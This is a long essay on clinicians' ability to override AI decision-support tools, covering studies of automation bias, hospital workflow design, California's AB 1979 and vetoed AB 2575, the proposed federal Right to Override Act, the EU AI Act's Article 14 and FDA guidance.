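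A citation seems more useful because the doctor can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources. The physicians rated whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA made the errors itself, so the researchers did not have to invent plausible ones.

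The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77 percent) | 8 of 23 (35 percent) |
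| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34 percent) | 23 of 25 (92 percent) |

Citations helped physicians accept good advice but made them worse at resisting bad advice. The second effect rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise which answers came with convincing citations. Physicians who were already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, Chanda and colleagues had told them to judge the citations separately from whether they believed the answer. Telling doctors to check the sources may therefore not be enough.

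A citation can also be accurate but irrelevant to the patient. A good trial of propranolol would support using it against migraine but would not show whether the bus driver has asthma. A list of the facts the software used would help his doctor more, because she could check them with him. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which indirectly supports showing such a list. Health Education England also describes software that warns the doctor when a patient is unlike those in its training data, such as someone who has had part of a lung removed. Neither source cites a trial showing that such displays make doctors catch more errors.

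Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice more clearly than explanations do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias that the less advanced trainees had. The sample was small, but the more experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were also less prone to this bias. A hospital could therefore give junior doctors working alone at night a senior colleague to ring when the software's advice surprises them. But wrong advice may not surprise them, and experienced clinicians sometimes dismiss good advice.

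### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Clinicians also respond to advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real sepsis patients whose records came from a hospital database. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from the AI Clinician, a model that recommends how much intravenous fluid to give over the next four hours and what dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

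Seven participants ignored the AI throughout, while two accepted some part of its advice every time. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, mostly deferring to the AI when they were unsure. The other 12 negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation and changing, postponing or dropping others. One wanted to start with fluids and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient had not responded. Another agreed with the general plan and was glad to let the AI set the amount of fluid.

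Nobody knows which of these choices were right, because doctors often can't tell what the best treatment for sepsis is at a given moment. The seven who ignored the AI may have been sensible. One of them had specific reasons for giving a patient fluids, including her age and lack of heart problems.

With explanations, participants rated the AI as more useful and were more confident, but they did not follow it more often. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42 percent of the time with or without explanations, compared with 33 percent when they saw no recommendation. Everyone saw the recommendations without explanations first, so growing familiarity may account for some of the better ratings.

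Software that offers only "accept" and "reject" makes it hard for clinicians to follow part of a recommendation. Suppose it recommends fluids and a vasopressor, but the doctor wants to give fluids first and see whether they are enough. If she accepts, she orders a drug she does not yet want. If she rejects, she has to enter the fluids order herself. In a hurry, she may accept both. The override record will also be misleading. If ten doctors all gave the fluids and held back the drug, the record could show an override rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on which button each doctor pressed.

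The software could instead let her respond to each part separately by accepting it, changing the dose, postponing it to a stated time or declining it. She would then get exactly the orders she wanted, and the record would show which part she disagreed with.

However, a doctor who accepts only part of a recommendation is giving a different treatment. The AI Clinician estimates the value of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose together, so its estimate for the pair doesn't apply to the fluid alone. It already covers 25 dose combinations, and could show the doctor its estimate for the one she is about to order if enough past patients had received it. It could not estimate the value of a two-hour delay, because it works in four-hour steps. Sivaraman and colleagues did not test letting clinicians respond to each part of a recommendation separately, so the case for doing so rests on how clinicians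 behaved without that option.

Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI's recommendation differed from theirs, they would go into the room, raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound scan to judge how much fluid to give. This is a good way to settle a disagreement because the result doesn't depend on the doctor's confidence or the AI's, but it takes time.

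### When rejecting advice takes longer than approving it

Shared CAIRE, the British project on AI decision support, looked at how different systems affect clinicians' work. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, describe how 21 doctors in diabetes and obstetrics each held three consultations with actors playing patients. The AI was a mock-up whose output the researchers had written in advance. They compared ordinary consultations with five arrangements, which fall into four kinds:

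| What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| Highlights relevant facts and risks | Decides with the patient |
| Recommends a treatment, with or without supporting information | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| Talks to the patient first, then gives the clinician the conversation and a recommendation | Reads both, then sees the patient and decides |
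| Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and arranges another consultation |

In the last arrangement, a doctor can approve with a signature but needs an appointment to veto, so a doctor with a full clinic has an obvious reason to sign. Health Education England adds that clinicians who are short of time, especially at the limits of their expertise, may prefer software that sounds decisive.

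The doctors generally preferred the AI that only highlighted information. Some liked having risk figures without needing to look them up. One found the transcript of the AI's conversation too wordy, and another said they would have gone back to the guidelines after a surprising recommendation. Bad advice can therefore create extra work when the doctor most needs time to think.

Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals use AI that provides information rather than recommendations until the law on defective products changes. Their evidence shows what doctors preferred, but doesn't show that they made better decisions. The information-only version can also unsettle doctors. One participant disagreed with its output, felt guilty for perhaps not knowing better, and found the experience unpleasant.

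A clinic that uses the sign-off arrangement could keep appointments free for rejected decisions, because otherwise doctors can reject a decision only if they are willing to run late. If the tool decides 40 cases a day and doctors reject one in 20, the clinic needs two free appointments a day. The Shared CAIRE study did not test keeping appointments free.

### Pressure to conform

Patients can worry about this pressure too. Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, interviewed 18 people with several long-term conditions about OPTIMAL, the prescribing tool that GPs, nurses and pharmacists had discussed in a separate study. A 71-year-old man asked whether the doctor might be under pressure "to conform to the given algorithm". Others expected the tool to help, for instance by reminding a GP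 about a patient's kidneys. Several doubted that a GP would have time to go through it, and some suggested longer appointments or sending patients the output beforehand. The interviewees had seen only a static mock-up about a fictional patient, and none had used the tool.

The Shared CAIRE consultations suggest that the man's fear is realistic. One doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start a patient on insulin and would otherwise have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. But the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidelines, so the pressure may have improved the decision. Another doctor, who disagreed with the AI in the same case, felt bewildered and lost confidence.

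Doctors described much the same feelings when the researchers had made the AI contradict the guidelines. One second-guessed themselves "quite a lot", and another thought they must be missing something. A doctor's unease is therefore a poor guide to whether she or the software is mistaken. If hospitals tell doctors to trust their own judgement, they will encourage bad overrides along with good ones.

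Doctors may also underestimate the pressure to follow AI advice. Lawton and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54 percent thought they would be confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. The doctors in the simulations were much more troubled when they actually disagreed with the AI.

Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to state in writing that they do not expect clinicians to defer to AI. The simulations show why doctors might welcome this, but not whether it would change what they do. The guidance would be more useful if it also included ways to settle a disagreement with the software, for instance by checking the fact it relied on or asking a colleague who has not seen its advice.

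Patients could help by asking the doctor whether she agrees with the software, but only if they know she is using it. In most of the simulated consultations, the doctor did not mention the software. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the doctor's discretion in most cases, partly because a disagreement might worry the patient. But the 71-year-old would presumably want to hear about disagreements most of all.

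### Liability as an incentive

The doctors in the Shared CAIRE study widely agreed that they would be liable if a patient came to harm. If a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient does badly, the patient's lawyer will ask why. She may still be liable if she follows the AI, but she can cite its advice in her defence. Lawton and colleagues cite research by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer as evidence that jurors think it more reasonable for a doctor to accept AI advice than to reject it, even when the advice departs from standard care. A doctor who believes this has a reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong.

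Jurors' views matter most in countries such as the United States, where juries decide many malpractice cases. In England, judges decide negligence claims using the Bolam test, which a doctor broadly passes if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. A doctor who overrode the software would need reasons that competent colleagues could accept, but she would not have to prove the software wrong. The bus driver's asthma would be such a reason, however accurate the software was for other patients. Equally, "the computer recommended it" would be a weak defence if no responsible doctor would have prescribed propranolol to him.

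Shared CAIRE tried a version of the Bolam test by asking other clinicians to review transcripts of the consultations. The reviewers agreed with the outcome 73 percent of the time. Doctors evidently can't count on every colleague's support, but the test doesn't require unanimity.

One remedy is for doctors to record the reasons for their decisions, as malpractice insurers already want, so that they don't have to rely on memory years later. Lawton and colleagues also propose that companies selling AI that recommends treatments should indemnify clinicians who follow its advice, in full or in part. This would keep clinicians from taking all the blame for a bad product, but it could make the incentive problem worse by protecting a doctor financially only if she followed the advice. An indemnity that also covered reasonable overrides would avoid this. A law against retaliation would help clinicians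 who fear discipline, as the nurse at UC Davis did.

### Recording the clinician's view first

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors should record their own view before seeing the software's advice. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which some clinicians used AI for a first opinion and others for a second. Both groups diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources, and the summary does not report that either order was better.

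The physicians who used CORA had all recorded their own answer first. When that answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they still abandoned it in 17 of 48 cases. Recording an answer first therefore does not guarantee that doctors will keep it, though more of them might have abandoned theirs if they had not recorded it.

Recording her view also lets the software ask for a reason when she abandons it. Many systems ask for a reason only when a doctor overrides them, which makes agreeing easier. If she had written "candesartan" and then switched to propranolol, the screen could show both and ask which fact changed her mind. She might answer that she hadn't known candesartan had already failed, which is a good reason, or realise that she has no good reason. Answering this for every prescription would be tiresome, so a hospital could require it only when a mistake would be serious.

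A confirmation step meant to make clinicians think could instead discourage hesitant overrides, so designers should be careful about where they put it. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists reviewing AI assessments of depression and trauma, and reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's assessment by 23 percent. The rise may be largely a product of the simulation's rules, because the program turned an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist favoured the override too weakly. That rule is still a plausible guess about how people behave.

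### How to test whether an override works

A hospital can find out whether its override works by testing staff on a training copy of the software. It would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and not reveal which were which. The people tested should be those who will use the system, including junior doctors on night shifts, and they should work at their usual pace. The hospital would then measure:

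- how many wrong recommendations they rejected;
- how many right ones they rejected;
- whether the correct treatment was ordered in time.

The test has to include correct recommendations, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error. Errors should also be fairly rare, as they would be in clinical practice. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions on nearly a third of the later mammograms, which might have made some of them suspicious.

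The test needs more cases when errors are rare. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the hospital needs 400 cases to include 20 errors, or ten cases each for 40 clinicians. Even if they caught all 20, the true rate of missed errors could be as high as about 14 percent. The test would also understate the pressure on clinicians, who can't be sued over a simulated patient. A good result would therefore justify only a supervised pilot, but a bad one would be reason enough to change the system before it reached patients.

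After a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, someone should ask her whether she doubted it. If she didn't, she needs better information or a colleague to consult. If she had doubts but followed it anyway, the hospital should ask what stopped her from overriding it, because she may have needed more time, the authority to refuse, or assurance that she would not be punished for refusing.

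## Whether the law should guarantee an override

A clinician who is sure that the software is wrong may still lack permission to reject its advice, or may fear punishment if she does. Legislators have begun to deal with both problems. Their bills concern three separate questions:

- Must the clinician be able to override the software?
- May her employer punish her for doing so?
- If she follows bad advice instead, who compensates the patient?

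A law can guarantee clinicians an override without protecting them from penalties for using it or settling who is liable when they don't. For example, a hospital that has to let a nurse delay the blood draw after a sepsis alert could still give her a poor performance review for delaying it. If she follows a wrong alert and the patient is harmed, the developer could argue that she should have overridden it.

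### California's AB 1979

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever decision support software informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

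Earlier drafts were stricter. The California Nurses Association's March fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), describes a ban on using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's clinical judgement. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April draft barred clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required professionals to exercise independent judgement when approving decisions based on that output. Legislators later dropped the ban on relying solely on the software and required only that clinicians keep the ability to exercise judgement.

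That change matters if a doctor signs 40 AI-drafted treatment plans in ten minutes without reading them. Her clinic would have breached the April draft. Under the enacted law, it can argue that nothing stopped her from reading them, although a regulator might answer that her workload prevented it. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, incorrectly describes a duty to ensure that clinicians exercise judgement. *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard, correctly describes a duty to preserve their ability to do so.

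The provisions on clinical judgement do not mention overrides or define reasonable steps, so it is unclear what they would change for the nurse at UC Davis who believed she needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. The hospital could argue that a quick call to a physician is a reasonable step, especially if the sepsis protocol amounts to a physician's order, which a nurse usually can't cancel. The nurse could argue that nobody can exercise independent judgement under threat of discipline. Regulators or courts will have to settle this after the law takes effect.

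The law may also fail to cover many of the alerts that clinicians override most often. It applies to AI systems, which California defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A learned sepsis model fits that definition, but a hand-written rule that warns against giving propranolol to patients with asthma arguably doesn't.

Enforcement looks weak. The medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the rules, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. In its summaries of several earlier drafts, the legislature noted that the new duties on hospitals and clinics would expand the scope of a crime, because violating their licensing laws is generally a crime. In its summary of the enacted version, it made that point only about the bill's confidentiality rules for health chatbots. The bill creates no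 new complaint procedure for nurses whose hospitals leave them no real choice.

### What nurses, hospitals and physicians wanted

The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored AB 1979 and a companion bill, AB 2575. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presents them as a pair that would defend nurses' judgement and hold corporations accountable.

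Hospitals at first opposed AB 1979. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) told the Assembly on behalf of the California Hospital Association that AI tools already help clinicians by detecting illness earlier and reducing burnout, and urged members to vote no unless they amended the bill. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies thought the bill defined AI too broadly and feared it would cover widely used tools that were already regulated. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the association became neutral after the amendments. Hospitals presumably expect to comply without changing much.

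Physicians' views are harder to determine. In August, the Medical Board of California listed America's Physician Groups and the California Radiological Society as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. America's Physician Groups represents medical groups, which would have to comply as employers, so its position may differ from that of the doctors who work for them. The California Medical Association, the state's largest doctors' organisation, is listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The board, which licenses physicians, was neutral.

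The bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, cited in support of it an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 percent. She acknowledged that the experiment also shows the limits of keeping a human involved. The clinicians made the diagnoses themselves and could disregard the AI, so a law preserving that freedom would not have prevented the drop.

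### AB 2575 and the governor's veto

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. It dealt with punishment and compensation, which AB 1979 leaves out.

The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her override of the software's output or her reliance on it. She could have complained to the state Labor Commissioner. The protection for reliance would have helped a doctor whose hospital blamed her for following advice she had good reason to accept.

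By May, legislators had added the word "solely" to the ban (Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), making it hard to apply. Suppose a nurse skips a blood draw, the patient turns out to have sepsis and the hospital suspends her. The hospital will say it suspended her for poor care. The commissioner would have to decide whether the care was poor to determine whether the override was the only reason.

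Holland & Knight report that Newsom considered the "solely" standard impractical and objected that the commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. His point about expertise is fair, but legislators could address it and keep the protection. The commissioner could ask the nursing board, or clinicians who don't know which hospital is involved, whether the override was reasonable. The commissioner would then decide only why the hospital punished the nurse. Reviewers who use the same criteria usually agree on whether an override was reasonable.

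The rule on compensation concerned a defence called superseding cause. In negligence law, a later event can be so decisive that whoever made the earlier mistake is no longer liable. Suppose the bus driver's asthma is in his record, the software recommends propranolol anyway, his doctor signs the order and he has a severe attack. The developer might argue that it owes him nothing because the doctor's failure to override the recommendation was a superseding cause.

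AB 2575 would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, including the hospital. It would not have made the doctor immune, since a defendant could still have presented evidence of her share of the fault. A jury might have assigned 60 percent to her and 40 percent to the developer.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, Newsom's veto message does not discuss this provision, so his view of it is unknown. California already bars developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto they can still try to argue that the clinician should have stopped it. Courts may often reject that argument, because a later mistake usually cancels earlier liability only if it was hard to foresee, and developers can easily foresee that a doctor will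 follow their software's advice.

The June version also gave clinicians a right to information that could have helped them decide when to override. On request, a hospital would have had to list its decision support systems and describe each one's intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The legislature's summary of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), omits this requirement. Newsom did sign SB 503, a bill on biased software that requires developers to give similar documentation to the organisations that use their systems, but not to individual nurses.

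He also signed SB 947, which limits how employers use software to make decisions about staff. From July 2027, an employer will need more than a program's output to justify discipline. If monitoring software flagged a nurse for overriding too often, a manager would need other evidence to discipline her. The law doesn't clearly stop a manager from treating the overrides themselves as misconduct.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, and that both vetoed bills would have protected health care workers. Legislators may reconsider protection against retaliation, since Holland & Knight say Newsom praised the aims of AB 2575 and urged legislators to revisit them.

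### The federal Right to Override Act

A US Senate bill, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), would go further than either Californian bill. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. Both sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the Senate. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

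It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output. It covers algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so it would apply to ordinary drug alerts. An employer that used such software would have to:

- let a health professional override it in a timely manner if she judges this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law;
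- train staff in how to use the software, when and how to override it, how the developer built it and where it may be biased or unreliable;
- consult a committee that has at least as many non-managers as managers, includes any union and meets at least every three months;
- prohibit the sharing of override data that could identify a particular professional.

The bill doesn't define "timely". A hospital could probably still ask for a reason, since typing one takes seconds. But the test is the clinician's own judgement, so a hard stop that only a colleague can release would probably be illegal. Even the recommended block on daily methotrexate might be illegal, despite its strong safety case. A pharmacist could still refuse to supply the drug, because she would be using her own judgement rather than enforcing the software's block.

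The committee would give clinicians a regular say in how their hospital uses AI. The hospital would have to review the committee's suggestions but would not have to adopt them, and the developer would have no duty to consider them.

The limit on sharing data has two exceptions, for telling a patient about a decision in her care and for legal proceedings such as malpractice cases. Hospitals could still review how well the software performs. The limit would make it harder to circulate rankings of doctors by compliance. But read literally, it could also prevent a hospital from showing a doctor's reason for an override to colleagues who read the patient's record. That could rule out the kind of written justification that reduced antibiotic prescribing in the Boston and Los Angeles trial, and keep the next doctor from learning why a colleague ignored a warning. An exception for staff who treat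 the patient would solve this.

An employer could not punish a professional for an override that met the bill's conditions. Punishment would include dismissal, a bad performance review, a more burdensome schedule and a refusal to allow work from home. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. The professional could also sue, and a court could award her three times her losses, or between $5,000 and $20,000 for each unlawful punishment. The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies, training and committees, with civil fines but no criminal referrals.

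The bill largely avoids the problem with "solely" by adopting the burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. A worker who filed a complaint with the Department of Labor would have to show that her override contributed to the punishment. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her the same way without the override.

But the bill might protect too many overrides. It covers any override the professional judged appropriate, whether or not that judgement was reasonable. A doctor who sincerely dismisses every warning about kidney function could claim protection, even though most such overrides in two Boston studies were inappropriate. The bill leaves malpractice law in place, so her patients could still sue, but only after someone had been hurt. AB 2575 at least left unchanged the worker's duty to meet the standard of care.

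The federal bill also has no rule about a clinician who fails to override. The developer could still try to blame her.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interrupt the system, and decide in any particular situation not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

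An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 14 was due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly. If legislators accept the proposal, the duty would apply to these devices only through later sector-specific rules.

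Article 14 gives an override only to the people whom the hospital assigns to oversee the system, and another article requires the hospital to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could assign a senior doctor and leave the nurse at the bedside to call him. Even if the developer complied fully, she would be in much the same position as the nurse at UC Davis. Article 14 also has no rule on retaliation.

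European law is clearer about compensation. A 2024 directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not let a manufacturer reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, but the directive protects him against the developer's argument at least as well as AB 2575 would have.

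### What the FDA means by independent review

Whether the FDA regulates decision support software as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check the advice. Congress created the exemption in 2016. The FDA's current guidance on it dates from January 2026. To fall outside device regulation, software has to meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
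- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what inputs it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition, because the clinician has no time to review that information. A sepsis alarm would therefore normally still count as a device.

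The guidance gives developers a reason to make their software's reasoning visible, since they can then avoid device regulation, but it doesn't give clinicians a right to override the software. A hospital could order its doctors to follow exempt software, and a doctor may be free to ignore a regulated device.

The exemption assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for the advice will catch its mistakes. The CORA study casts doubt on that, because physicians who thought the model's citations supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. Developers who use the exemption should have to show that clinicians can catch errors and that they do so in practice.

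### Comparing the five approaches

| Measure | Must an override exist? | May an employer punish its use? | Who pays if a clinician fails to override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979, from January 2027 | Clinicians must keep the ability to use their judgement | No explicit rule | No rule |
| AB 2575, vetoed | A statement of state policy only | Not solely for an override | Developers and hospitals could not use her failure to escape liability altogether |
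| Right to Override Act, proposed | Yes, in a timely manner | No, if she judged it appropriate | No rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, for devices from August 2028 | Yes, for those assigned to oversee the system | No rule | Other EU law applies |
| FDA guidance, January 2026 | No | No rule | No rule |

### A legal right or professional standards

One argument for leaving overrides to professional standards is that doctors already have a duty to reject bad advice. The Medical Board of California notes that only a licensed person may practise medicine in the state, and that physicians must take the care that a reasonably prudent colleague would. A doctor who prescribes propranolol knowing that the bus driver has asthma has breached that standard, even if the software recommended it.

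A profession can also raise its standards for overrides as evidence accumulates, whereas a statute protecting every sincere override would stay the same until legislators changed it. This matters because clinicians who keep overriding as before can start to do more harm than good once the software makes fewer mistakes.

But these standards bind the clinician and do little to restrain her employer. A nursing board can discipline a nurse who draws blood for no good reason, but it usually can't stop her hospital from disciplining her for refusing. In Australia's home-care programme, assessors' professional standards were no help once the government had removed the override, and the Ombudsman recommended changing the law.

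A legal right to override can also leave the clinician worse off without a rule on compensation. Once the law guarantees her right to reject the advice, the developer can more easily argue that the harm was her fault. California has arguably created this problem by enacting AB 1979 without AB 2575. She may also expect jurors to judge an override more harshly than compliance, as some experiments suggest.

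The better case is for a law that protects the clinician's ability to object without treating her as always right. It would require a fast way to set the software's advice aside, but would allow a hard stop where exceptions are rare and someone on duty can release the order quickly. Employers could not punish an override that competent colleagues would consider reasonable given the facts she had. Developers and hospitals could argue that she shared the blame, but not that her failure to intervene cleared them completely. The profession would still decide what counts as good care.

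A law guaranteeing an override might not change much in practice, because many clinicians follow wrong advice without noticing the error. California could test this by comparing how often nurses override sepsis alerts, and how often hospitals discipline them for it, before and after January 2027. AB 1979 does not require hospitals to report either figure.

### Whether these laws reach individualisation options

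None of the five measures requires software to have an individualisation option. A clinic complies with AB 1979 if the doctor can reject propranolol for the bus driver, even if the software cannot take account of the driver's dislike of drowsiness. Article 14 likewise concerns what people can do with an output once the system has produced it.

Some of the laws could encourage such controls indirectly. SB 503 requires reasonable steps to keep groups such as older patients from receiving worse care, and a hospital might respond by changing a threshold. That change would apply to the whole group, and a particular 80-year-old might still want something different. The Right to Override Act would make employers review feedback about outputs that clinicians frequently override, which might reveal a missing setting. The FDA's advice to display missing inputs would help a doctor notice that the software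 has no record of a patient's asthma, but she could correct this only if the developer had built a field for it.

Informed consent law comes closer to protecting the patient's priorities. Since *Cobbs v. Grant* in 1972, California doctors have had to explain the available choices and their dangers, so that patients can decide for themselves. The driver's doctor therefore has to discuss alternatives even if the software offers only one drug. But this duty applies to the doctor, so the developer can leave the ranking as it is.

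Legislators would struggle to write a general right to individualisation, because they can't list in advance every preference that might matter to a patient. They could more easily require developers to state what their software's ranking maximises. If Watson for Oncology had carried the label "ranked by disease-free survival", a patient who cared most about avoiding vomiting could have seen that its list of treatments did not reflect her priorities.

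## What a disagreement shows and how its record should be used

A doctor and her software may disagree because at least one of them is wrong, because one had a fact the other lacked, or because the decision is a choice between two harms that has no single right answer. Pozzi and colleagues discuss an invented case in which it is hard to tell which of these explains the disagreement.

### A small clot in the lung

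A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a small clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Anticoagulants would keep the clot from growing but could cause another bleed. Untreated embolisms can be fatal, though clots this small may not always need treatment. The guidelines leave room for the doctor's judgement.

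The hospital has used PE-TER for more than five years, and the system performs about as well as clinicians. It recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, who is experienced, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about bleeding.

If Dr Parker deferred to the software, as some philosophers think clinicians should when it is more reliable than they are, she would prescribe the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that good performance does not make PE-TER an authority on this patient. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about the earlier trouble with anticoagulants. PE-TER, in their account, bases its advice on people who were "comparatively stable and overall healthy", a poor comparison for someone with kidney disease and a previous bleed. However, the case is only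 a mild test of deference, because Bjerring and Busch's duty to defer applies to software that outperforms the doctor, and PE-TER merely matches her.

If the doctor overruled PE-TER, the patient would get no drug. Pozzi and colleagues point out that guidelines requiring that doctors be able to overrule an AI rarely explain when they should, so a doctor might reject good advice because she dislikes algorithms. Their example of a harmful override is from Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured on a roller coaster in 2015 after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

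They suggest that PE-TER's advice might instead lead Dr Parker to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. That may be sensible, but a compromise isn't necessarily safer. If the patient needs either the full dose or nothing, the short course is wrong in both cases.

### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a doctor can go ahead if the software confirms her diagnosis, but another physician has to give a second opinion if it contradicts her.

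Kempt and Nagel reason that two doctors who disagree can each explain their view until one convinces the other. A doctor can't do that with software that has found correlations but has no reasons for its output. They compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before he can explain it. They would not let the doctor simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because nobody could then answer for it.

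Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and raise two practical objections. Waiting for another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The objection about delay seems weak in their case because the patient is stable, Dr Parker already plans to wait, and a phone call to a specialist takes minutes. The objection would be much stronger if the patient's blood pressure were collapsing.

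Their better objection is that the rule requires no check when doctor and software agree, although both can be wrong. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, also questioned whether doctors should have to justify themselves only when they disagree with the software. If the accuracy of each stays the same, fewer disagreements mean fewer second opinions but more missed errors. In the earlier example, the doctor is right about 80 patients in 100 and the software about 90. If they disagree about only ten patients, the rule sends those ten to a colleague, but both are wrong about another ten, and their agreement seems to confirm the wrong answer. If they disagree about 30, every wrong answer triggers a second opinion.

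The rule gives the doctor another reason to record her view first. Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that she could otherwise fit her diagnosis to the software's.

### Matching the response to the source

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement, because the right response depends on the source of the disagreement. They distinguish disagreements about the evidence, about how much weight it deserves and about values. A doctor should also check whether the system was built for this kind of patient.

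| Source of the disagreement | How it might arise with Dr Parker | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts | The record that PE-TER uses lacks the earlier bleed | Enter the bleed and run the software again |
| Different readings of the same facts | The bleed is in the record, but Dr Parker thinks another is much more likely than PE-TER predicts | Ask a colleague who has seen neither answer, or get another test |
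| Different values | She accepts the predictions, but the patient fears a bleed more than another clot | Change the weights or the goal with the patient |
| Use outside the system's purpose | The developers trained PE-TER only on large clots | Set the advice aside and report the fault |

Comparing facts first makes sense because it is quick and may end the disagreement. If PE-TER has no field for earlier bleeding, Dr Parker can override the advice for this patient and ask the developer to add one.

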